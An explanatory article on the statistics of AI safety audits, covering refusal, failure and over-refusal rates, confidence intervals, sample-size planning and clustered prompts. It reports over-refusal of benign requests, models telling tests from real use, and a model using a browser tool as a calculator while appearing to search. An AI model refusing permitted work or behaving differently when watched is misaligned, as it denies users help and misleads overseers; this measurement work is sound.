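# Sample sizes and stability for estimating refusal and failure rates in safety audits

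## What a safety audit estimates, and the statistics it needs

A safety audit of a language model tests how the model handles requests it should decline and requests it should answer. The auditor sends the model a list of prompts, a grader (a person, a rule or another model) labels each reply, and the auditor reports how often each label came up. Developers publish such figures when they release a model. Anthropic's account of its model Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests and a low rate of refusals on benign ones, and OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports gains over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. These figures come from a finite list of prompts and a finite number of replies, so another list, or another pass through the same list, would have given somewhat different figures. The statistics of an audit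 mostly serve to estimate how large those differences would be.

### Refusal, failure and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of replies that decline the request. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same measure as "reject rate" and notes that it needs context and a breakdown by type of input.

A failure is a reply that breaks the rule being audited, usually by complying with a request that the model should have refused. The failure rate is the probability of a failure over a stated population of prompts and runs, where a run is one reply sampled from the model to one prompt. A model's word choice is normally partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and compliance in another. Developers often report the complement of the failure rate. In its 2025 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus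 4.1, Anthropic reported a harmless-response rate of 98.76%, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, and described the improvement as slight. The failure rate, however, fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, a drop of more than half.

Over-refusal is the opposite error, the refusal of a benign request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, an ordinary programming question that contains an alarming word. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests tends to make it refuse more of these as well. The refusal rate on benign prompts, called the over-refusal rate, should therefore be reported separately. A model that refused everything would make no errors on an audit's harmful prompts but would be useless on the benign ones, and a single refusal rate pooled over both could not distinguish it from a good model tested mostly on harmful prompts.

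A reply that is not a refusal is not necessarily a failure. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) had two judge models sort replies into four classes: complied, partial, refused, and asked for clarification. A clarifying question about a harmful request is neither a refusal nor a failure, and a partial answer may well be a failure. Jordan counted a reply as compliance only if both judges did, which is cautious in a study of what makes models comply. The same rule would be less cautious for counting failures in an audit, because any reply the judges disagreed about would count as safe.

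### What has to accompany a rate

A failure rate depends on how it is measured as well as on the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that changing the procedure for eliciting replies, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling protocol changes the rate even when the model stays the same. In an ordinary audit, these factors are the prompts, the run settings and the grader.

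The framing of the prompts can greatly change a model's refusal rate. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports refusal rates on biological research prompts under a baseline framing and four alternatives, with 180 replies from each model under each framing. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time at baseline and 86.7% under one of the alternatives, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6% of the time under both. The gap between the two models was therefore 80 percentage points at baseline and about 6 under the alternative. Collecting more replies under only one of these framings would not reveal that difference.

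A list of harmful prompts can also include prompts that aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found requests for tips on adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge their subscribers. Of the ten prompts under political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. A high "failure" rate on such a list largely reflects models answering reasonable questions.

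Run settings include the number of replies drawn per prompt and the rule for combining them. Chouldechova and colleagues analyze a comparison between two methods of attack on a Llama 2 model. The method with a reported success rate of 89% drew 392 replies to each prompt and submitted the most promising one for grading, while the method with a reported rate of 31% drew only one. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a failure in one run, the chance of at least one failure in 392 runs is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Both reported rates can be correct, but they measure different things. Here "failure rate" means the rate with one reply per prompt unless stated otherwise.

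Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, belongs in the same statement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to get steadier results, because doing so can change the quantity being measured. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. At normal temperature, its average score is 2/3. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, which removes the noise within each question but moves the average to 3/4.

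The auditor should also say whether the audit tests the model alone or the whole product. Providers run separate classifiers that can block a request or a reply. The user gets no answer whether a classifier blocks the exchange or the model refuses, but only the refusal is the model's own behavior. Jordan logged blocks and refusals separately.

Two 2026 papers report an "over-refusal rate" on prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of benign requests that look harmful, but they grade replies differently. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses a program that compares the opening of each reply with a dictionary of stock refusals and counts a refusal when the similarity exceeds 0.6, regardless of the rest of the reply. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a language model to classify each reply as a direct answer, direct refusal or indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal. A reply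 that apologises and then helps in full is likely to count as a refusal under the first method and an answer under the second. The reverse is probably true of a reply that switches to a safer subject without apologising. The two rates should therefore not be reported in the same table as if they measured the same thing.

### The fixed set, the population and deployment

Even if the auditor has stated all of this, a reported failure rate of 3% may refer to any of three quantities.

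The fixed-set rate is the model's average failure probability on these exact prompts. The population rate is the average over the wider range of prompts the list is meant to represent, such as all the ways someone might ask for help with fraud. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an overview of the US standards institute's guide to evaluation statistics, makes this distinction for tests of ability, using the terms benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The estimates of the two rates are often similar, but their uncertainty differs. On a fixed set, the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling, which the auditor can average away with more runs. An estimate of the population rate also depends on which prompts were chosen, and running each prompt more often doesn't remove that uncertainty. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized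 accuracy.

Most auditors want the population rate, because they have no special interest in the particular prompts they tested. To estimate it, they have to treat those prompts as random draws from what Miller calls a super-population, which is hypothetical, infinite and unseen. This is a substantive assumption, because people write audit prompts, often from templates, rather than sampling them at random.

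The deployment rate is the share of failures among the replies that users actually receive. It depends on what users ask, which test prompts seldom resemble. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests from production and from human red-teamers (people paid to provoke failures). Such requests are useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how common they are. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test prompts to real traffic, even a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the deployment rate, because users may often send the kinds of requests that cause failures and that the test barely covers. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 among themselves and 0.057 against the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, however,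 and how closely the test sets resemble real attack traffic is unknown.

Developers who hold the logs can use a more direct method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. This method also addresses the problem that models can often tell a test from real use. A detector model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams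 and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have corrected. They describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled, and the rates as outputs of a fixed grading procedure that may be imperfect.

### An invented audit

In a hypothetical example, an auditor sends one model 600 harmful requests and 400 benign ones, collects one reply to each, and grades every reply by the same rule.

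| Part of the invented audit | Prompts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: 10 categories × 6 templates × 10 wordings | 600 | 18 failures (3.0%) |
| One of the 10 harm categories | 60 | 0 failures |
| Benign requests | 400 | 24 refusals (6.0%) |

A template here is a basic request, such as one for a fake invoice, and the wordings are ten ways of putting it.

The simplest model of such data treats each reply as a Bernoulli trial, an event with two possible outcomes, in which failure has a fixed probability p. If n replies are independent and share the same p, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of n. If the clean category had the same 3% failure rate as the rest, the probability of no failures in its 60 replies would be 0.97^60,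 which is about 0.16, or about one in six.

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples. For a proportion it is √(p(1 − p)/n), with the observed rate used in place of the unknown p. For the harmful requests, this is √(0.03 × 0.97/600) = 0.0070, or 0.70 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. This does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from 1.6% to 4.4%. The over-refusal rate has a standard error of 1.19 percentage points, so its interval runs from 3.7% to 8.3%.

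Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value, and it can be well below the stated 95%. With 100 prompts and a true failure rate of 1%, for example, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99^100, or 37%. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0, which misses the true rate, so coverage is only about 63%. Other formulas, including the Wilson interval that *RefusalBench* used, give coverage closer to 95% when there are few failures.

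These calculations concern the population rate. Suppose the model failed on the same 18 of the 600 prompts, and no others, in every run. Its fixed-set failure rate would be exactly 3%, with nothing left to estimate. The interval from 1.6% to 4.4% would still be a fair estimate of the failure rate on other prompts of the same kind, provided that the 600 were independent draws. NIST likewise notes that the usual formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

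The auditor must also decide what counts as one trial. According to the Claude 2 model card, which Kaur cites, this early Anthropic model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. If each prompt is one trial, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per reply, which is closer to what a user experiences.

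### From one model to a table of models

When an auditor sends the same prompts to several models, the results form a table with one row per model, one column per prompt and the graded outcome in each cell. In this small made-up example, 1 is a refusal and 0 is any other reply.

| | Harmful A | Harmful B | Benign C | Benign D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
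| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first principal component of this table is the weighted sum of its columns that captures as much of the variance between the models as possible. Each later component does the same for the remaining variance. Here the first component has weights of about 0.37 for A and C and 0.60 for B and D, and it captures 75% of the variance. It ranks the models from Model 1, which refuses everything, to Model 4, which refuses nothing.

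With only four models and four prompts, it would be rash to call such a component "general caution" and score each model on it, because one changed cell could alter the weights. Larger tables may have the same problem. The failure rate is also uncertain, since the 18 failures among the 600 harmful requests might be spread over many templates or concentrated in two. The auditor therefore needs to estimate how precise the 3.0% is, and whether any common dimension found across models would still appear with other prompts or other models.

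## Choosing the number of prompts for a given precision

In the invented audit, 600 harmful prompts gave a failure rate of 3.0%, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way. An auditor who hasn't written the prompts yet can choose the margin first and then solve for the number of prompts. The arithmetic is simplest when each prompt gets one reply and the prompts are drawn independently from the population of interest. Prompts that share a template usually provide less information each, so an audit built from templates needs more prompts than the formulas below give.

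### From a margin to a number of prompts

The margin of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors, or d = z√(p(1 − p)/n) with z = 1.96. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

n = z²p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the rate the auditor expects and d is the margin, both written as proportions. For a rate near 50% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.25/0.0025, which rounds up to 385.

| Expected rate | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±1 point |
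|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 9,604 |
| 10% | 139 | 385 | 3,458 |
| 2% | – | – | 753 |

The table leaves out margins larger than the rate itself. Because the formula divides by d², reducing the margin from 3 percentage points to 1 takes nine times as many prompts.

The auditor must estimate p before the audit measures it. An earlier version of the model or a pilot run can provide a rough estimate. Without one, p = 0.5 is the cautious choice because p(1 − p) is largest there, and 385 prompts will keep the margin within 5 points whatever the true rate. If the estimate is too low, the margin will be wider than planned. For example, an auditor who plans for a 2% rate and sends 753 prompts gets a margin of 1.6 points instead of 1 if the true rate is 5%.

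### Small rates need a relative margin

Fixed margins stop being useful when failures are rare. For an expected failure rate of 0.1% and a margin of 1 percentage point, the formula gives 39 prompts. An audit of that size has a 96% chance of finding no failures. The margin is also ten times the expected rate, which is too wide to help decide whether the model is acceptable.

For rare failures it makes more sense to set the margin as a fraction r of the rate. Substituting d = rp gives

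n = z²(1 − p)/(r²p)

so estimating a rate of 0.1% to within half its value, that is between 0.05% and 0.15%, takes about 15,350 prompts.

| Expected failure rate | Prompts for ±50% of the rate | Prompts for ±25% of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 140 | about 550 |
| 1% | about 1,520 | about 6,090 |
| 0.1% | about 15,350 | about 61,400 |

The expected number of failures is np, which for small rates is roughly z²/r² whatever the rate is. This is about 15 failures for a margin of ±50% of the rate, 61 for ±25% and 384 for ±10%. The relative precision of a small estimated failure rate therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures the audit finds. The 18 failures in the invented audit give a margin of about 46% of the rate, and 18 failures in 6,000 prompts would give nearly the same relative margin around a rate of 0.3%.

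If the true failure rate is lower than assumed, the auditor finds fewer failures than planned, and the margin of error is wider relative to the rate.

### Rates for each harm category

The formula applies to every rate the auditor wants to report, and most audits report by category as well as overall. The invented audit has ten categories of 60 prompts. In a category with a 3% failure rate, 60 prompts give a margin of 4.3 points, which is larger than the rate. Estimating a 3% rate to within 1 point in every category would take 1,118 prompts per category, or 11,180 in all.

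Published category figures often rest on far fewer prompts. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, sent four open-weight models 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali, spread over seven categories of 10 to 20 prompts. With ten prompts, a refusal rate of 50% has a margin of error of 31 percentage points. Dahir treats the category figures as indicating only direction, which seems right for samples this small.

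Reporting many intervals also raises the chance that at least one is wrong. If ten independent intervals each have 95% coverage, the chance that all ten contain their true rates is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the intervals. Each of the ten then becomes a 99.5% interval, with z = 2.81 instead of 1.96, and the required number of prompts roughly doubles, from 1,118 to 2,293 per category in the example.

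The auditor needs the correction for claims that rely on all ten intervals together, such as "no category has a failure rate above 5%" or a claim about whichever category looked worst in the results. An auditor who was interested in one category from the start can use its ordinary 95% interval.

### Four intervals for the same count

An auditor who observes k failures in n prompts, a rate of p̂ = k/n, can compute the interval in several ways. In the table below, B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the Beta distribution with parameters a and b lies. Beta distributions are probability distributions on the range from 0 to 1, and any statistics package can compute B(q; a, b).

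| Interval | Formula for the 95% limits | 18 failures in 600 | 1 failure in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) | 1.64% to 4.36% | −1.6% to 4.9% |
| Wilson | [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n) | 1.91% to 4.69% | 0.3% to 8.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | B(0.025; k, n − k + 1) to B(0.975; k + 1, n − k) | 1.79% to 4.70% | 0.04% to 8.9% |
| Beta | B(0.025; k + 1, n − k + 1) to B(0.975; k + 1, n − k + 1) | 1.91% to 4.69% | 0.4% to 8.8% |

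The textbook normal interval uses the standard error at the observed rate for both limits, although the standard error rises with the true rate. With three failures or fewer, the lower limit falls below zero at any realistic sample size.

The 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at p rather than at the observed rate. For 18 failures in 600 prompts, an observed rate of 3%, the standard error is 0.86 percentage points at the upper limit of 4.69% and 0.56 points at the lower limit of 1.91%, so the interval extends further above 3% than below it.

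The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which 18 or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 18 or fewer would have that probability. This guarantees coverage of at least 95% at every true rate, but usually makes the interval somewhat wider.

The Beta interval is a Bayesian credible interval. It starts from a uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and updates it with the data. Given that prior and those data, the interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. The prior is unrealistic for a recent model because it makes a 90% failure rate as likely as a 1% rate, but with 600 prompts it barely affects the interval.

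With 18 failures in 600 prompts, the interval limits differ between methods by about 0.3 percentage points at most. With one failure in 60, the normal interval's upper limit is 4.9%, while the other three methods give almost 9%.

### When the normal interval is good enough

The normal interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to test how many values are enough. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of independent results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. They then computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. They repeated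 the process with five random seeds.

With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with fewer questions. Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to the intended coverage even in the small sets, while Clopper-Pearson intervals tended to be too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta intervals, arguing that both are easy to compute and have no disadvantage when the sample is large.

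Miller argues for basing standard errors on the central limit theorem. The theorem holds for any score with finite variance, given enough questions, so the same formula, the square root of the sample variance divided by n, works for both pass/fail labels and graded scores. This approach also extends to related questions and to differences between models.

The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Miller's argument is about large evaluations, and Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of examples. Bowyer and colleagues don't give a sample size at which these intervals become safe to use, because it depends on the context.

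For a safety audit, the number of failures is a better guide than the number of prompts. The simulation spread the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, but recent models' failure rates tend to be near zero, where the normal interval does worst. In a direct binomial calculation with 600 prompts and a true failure rate of 3%, or about 18 expected failures, the normal interval covers the true rate about 94% of the time. With 5,000 prompts and a true rate of 0.1%, or about five expected failures, coverage drops to 87%. Wilson's interval has about 96% coverage in both cases.

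A normal interval around a small failure rate also tends to make the model look safer than it is, because when it misses the true rate, it is usually too low. In the 600-prompt case, the true failure rate lies above the whole interval in about 5% of samples and below it in about 1%. In the 5,000-prompt case, it lies above the interval in about 12%.

The Wilson interval is a sensible default for a single refusal or failure rate, but it requires a whole number of failures among independent prompts. If the auditor averages several replies per prompt, each prompt's score can be a fraction, and it is simpler to apply Miller's formula to the prompt averages. The normal formula is also good enough for planning, where the guess at p usually causes more error than the shape of the interval.

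### The bootstrap at 100% refusal

Many evaluation tools compute intervals by bootstrapping. The tool draws n results at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the recomputed rates. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average, and in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals missed the true rate more than 5% of the time, much as normal intervals did.

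The bootstrap fails when every prompt gets the same result, as happened in Dahir's Somali study. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each refused all 100 English prompts, so all 10,000 resamples gave a refusal rate of 100% and the interval had no width. Dahir therefore reported Wilson intervals for those two results, from 96% to 100%.

The same weakness exists in milder form near 0% and 100%, where it is harder to notice. Aya-23-8B refused 5 of the 100 Somali prompts. Dahir's bootstrap interval for that rate is 1% to 10%, while Wilson's formula gives 2% to 11%. Dahir also ran 50 harmless Somali prompts as a check and reported a 34% over-refusal rate for Aya-23-8B, but no interval. Wilson's formula gives 22% to 48%.

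### Comparing two models

Auditors often want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one. If the two models answered separate lists of prompts, or if only the overall rates are available, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances:

p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B

If both models answered the same list of prompts, the auditor can estimate the difference between their rates more precisely by comparing them prompt by prompt. Some prompts are harder for both models to refuse, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. The variance of the estimated difference falls by twice the covariance between the models' results, divided by the number of prompts, n.

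Suppose a new version of the model in the hypothetical audit responds to the same 600 harmful prompts and fails on 9, including 7 that the old version also failed.

| | New version fails | New version does not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 7 | 11 |
| Old version does not fail | 2 | 580 |

The failure rate has dropped from 3.0% to 1.5%. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a standard error of 0.86 points for the difference and a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.2 points, which includes zero. In the paired analysis, b is the number of prompts on which only the old version failed, c is the number on which only the new version failed, and n is the total number of prompts. The difference is (b − c)/n and its variance is [b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n². With b = 11 and c = 2, the standard error is 0.60 points and the 95% interval is 0.3 to 2.7 points.

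McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two versions differ. If the versions were equally likely to fail, each of those 13 prompts would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would then have a probability of 2.2%, a p-value below the usual 5% threshold. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that computes this probability exactly when fewer than 25 prompts differ and uses an approximation otherwise.

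Pairing helps more when the models share more failures. When failures are rare, the unpaired variance is close to the total number of failures divided by n², here 27/n², and the paired variance is close to the number of prompts on which the models' results differ divided by n², here 13/n². Pairing would not reduce the variance if the two models failed on entirely different prompts.

Bowyer and colleagues found that the paired normal interval also undercovers in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation between the two sets of results, and offer a simpler method that ignores it. In the simpler method, the auditor draws a few thousand values from each model's Beta distribution and subtracts them in pairs. For 18 and 9 failures, the old version has the higher rate in about 96% of the draws. The same draws also give an interval for the ratio of the two rates,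 which the normal formula isn't designed to provide. Here, the new version's failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the old version's to slightly above it, so these counts don't establish that the new version halves the failure rate.

A very small p-value can still mislead if the auditor has tested the wrong outcome. Dahir used McNemar's test to compare refusals of the same prompts in English and Somali. For Aya-23-8B, 82 prompts drew a refusal only in English and 4 only in Somali, giving a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻²⁰. This sharp drop in refusals did not mean more failures in the sense used here, since the model complied with 17 of the harmful requests in English and only 4 in Somali. Another 91 Somali replies were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language.

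### Planning a comparison

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. For a test at significance level α with power 1 − β, the number of prompts each model must answer is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² V/δ²

where δ is the difference the auditor wants to detect and V is the variance of the difference on a single prompt. For separate lists, V = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B). For a shared list, the auditor subtracts twice the covariance. Miller's version of the formula splits V into a part due to the choice of prompts and a part due to randomness in the replies, because further runs can reduce only the latter.

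Detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% for an old model to 0.5% for a new one takes about 3,679 prompts per model, with 80% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level. The sum of the two variances, V, is 0.0099 + 0.0050 = 0.0149, the difference to detect, δ, is 0.005, and the multiplier is (1.645 + 0.842)² = 6.18. A two-sided test uses 1.96 in place of 1.645, which raises the number to about 4,670 per model. The one-sided test is defensible if the auditor only wants to know whether the new model is better. An audit that should also detect whether it is worse needs the two-sided test.

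Kaur uses the same scenario to assess eight public test sets and finds that none reaches 80% power. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, has a 23% chance of detecting the halving. The largest set, with 2,100 items, has a 59% chance.

Those calculations treat the two models' results as independent samples, which overestimates the number of prompts needed when both models answer the same list. The two-sided test would need about 1,560 prompts if the worse model also failed every prompt that the better one failed, and about 3,130 if it failed half of them. Unless a pilot run has measured this overlap, it is safer to plan for the estimate for independent samples.

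The formula also gives the smallest change that an existing list of prompts can reliably detect. With 600 prompts and an old failure rate of 3%, an unpaired two-sided test has 80% power to detect a drop only if the new rate is about 0.8% or lower. Detecting a drop to 1.5% with the same power would take about 1,530 prompts per model. The paired result in the example above was significant partly because the two versions happened to share so many failures.

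Audits of several models involve many comparisons, which raises the same problem as computing multiple intervals. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni's correction, it limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, but it misses fewer real differences. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the differences the auditor declares, which suits a first screening of many categories.

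Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. Without the correction, a normal test on the same scores gives each of these gaps a p-value between 0.01 and 0.03, so an analyst testing one pair at a time would have called all three significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so had to use an unpaired test. A paired test on the results for each question might well have separated some of these neighbours.

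### Published safety figures

Readers can apply these formulas to a developer's figures only if the developer states how many prompts were used. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and the total. None of the nine documents reported how strongly related prompts or replies were correlated. The review covered models up to Claude Opus 4, from 2025, but more recent summaries can be just as hard to check. The safety summary in Anthropic's July 2026 account of Claude Opus 5 gives no percentage, number of prompts or margin of error for the model's harmless-response rate or over-refusal rate, so readers cannot calculate an interval for either.

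A difference between two failure rates is hard to interpret without the number of prompts. The failure rate implied by Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 is 1.24%, which is 1.49 points below the rate for Claude Opus 4. With 300 prompts per model, the unpaired margin on that difference would be 2.2 points, so the drop could easily be chance. With 3,000 prompts per model, the margin would be 0.7 points and the improvement would be clear. The margin equals the difference at about 670 prompts per model.

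Over-refusal rates are often smaller still. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and treats the increase as an important deterioration. If the figures are treated as unpaired, distinguishing the difference from chance would take roughly 3,300 prompts per model for Sonnet 4.5 and roughly 13,800 for Opus 4.1. A rate of 0.05% implies at least about 1,800 replies, because one refusal among fewer would round to a higher figure. If the test was close to that minimum, neither difference would be distinguishable from chance without a paired analysis.

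## Allowing for related prompts and repeated runs

The formulas for the number of prompts assume that each prompt is drawn independently from the population. The invented audit doesn't meet this assumption because its 600 harmful prompts are ten wordings each of 60 templates. A model that writes a fake invoice in response to one wording will probably also write it for some of the other nine. After the first few wordings, more wordings of the same template add less information than prompts from new templates would. If all ten wordings always got the same result, the audit would contain only 60 independent prompts, and the interval around its 3.0% failure rate would be about three times as wide.

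### The design effect

Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, so it is 0 when prompts from one template are no more alike than any others and 1 when they always get the same result. The average of m outcomes from one cluster, each with variance σ², has the variance

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

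because each outcome contributes its own variance and a covariance of ρσ² with each of the other m − 1. The factor in brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who in 1965 compared the actual variance of a clustered sample with that of a simple random sample. If the clusters differ in size, the average size is a reasonable substitute for m.

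With ten wordings per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The effective sample size is 600/1.9, or about 316 prompts, and the standard error rises from 0.70 to 0.96 percentage points. Using 316 instead of 600 in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 1.9–4.7% to 1.6–5.5%. Kaur describes this kind of substitution as a rough approximation, but it is good enough for planning.

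| ρ within a template | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 600 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 316 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 162 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 109 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 60 | 4.3 |

An auditor planning an audit multiplies the number of prompts from the earlier formulas by the design effect. Estimating a 3% failure rate to within 1 point takes 1,118 independent prompts, but about 2,125 with ten wordings per template and ρ = 0.1. Adding more wordings per template helps only up to a point, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ. With 60 templates and ρ = 0.3, that limit is 200. Using more templates with fewer wordings each works much better. At ρ = 0.1, 600 prompts spread over 300 templates with two wordings each are equivalent to 545 independent prompts.

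The auditor needs a value for ρ before the audit, but a pilot run seldom provides a reliable one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate ρ precisely enough to set the size of the main trial. The auditor is safer planning for a range of values, such as 0.1 to 0.3, and checking whether the audit would still be useful at the upper end.

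### Clustered standard errors

Once the results are in, the auditor can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ separately. Miller recommends the clustered standard error

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score of prompt i in cluster c (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise) and s̄ is the overall failure rate. For every pair of prompts in the same cluster, the formula adds the product of their deviations from the average. Two failures in one template add a large positive amount, so the standard error grows when failures bunch together.

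The 18 failures in the invented audit could fall in many ways across the 60 templates. Three possibilities show how much the pattern matters.

| Where the 18 failures fall | Clustered standard error | Design effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in each of 18 templates | 0.59 points | 0.7 |
| 3 in each of 2 templates, 2 in each of 4, and 1 in each of 4 | 0.95 points | 1.9 |
| 9 in each of 2 templates | 2.09 points | 9.0 |

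The failure rate is 3.0% in every row. In the last row, the audit has found two bad templates, which is too few to show much about how common such templates are. The first row gives a smaller standard error than independent prompts would, but when the wordings are unrelated, failures are spread that evenly by chance about one time in thirteen. An auditor who gets a design effect below 1 should therefore keep the ordinary standard error.

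Miller compared the two standard errors using real results from Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Squaring the ratio of the two errors gives the design effect, which is then used to calculate the effective sample size.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
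|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Of these, MGSM is the most like an audit built from templates, since each cluster holds ten versions of one item. Its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28, at which the invented audit's 600 prompts would give about as much information as 170 independent ones. But MGSM tests mathematics rather than refusal of harmful requests, so this is only weak evidence of what ρ might be in an audit.

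The auditor also has to decide which groups to treat as clusters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of models on a test with 12,032 questions in 14 categories. The test was too small to separate four of the pairs when the questions were treated as independent, and six when the categories were treated as clusters. For one pair, clustering by category raised the number of questions required from 432 to 13,621. With about 860 questions per category, a ρ of only 0.04 is enough to produce this roughly 32-fold increase. Grouping the questions by difficulty left all nine pairs unresolved, and grouping them by narrower subjects left five.

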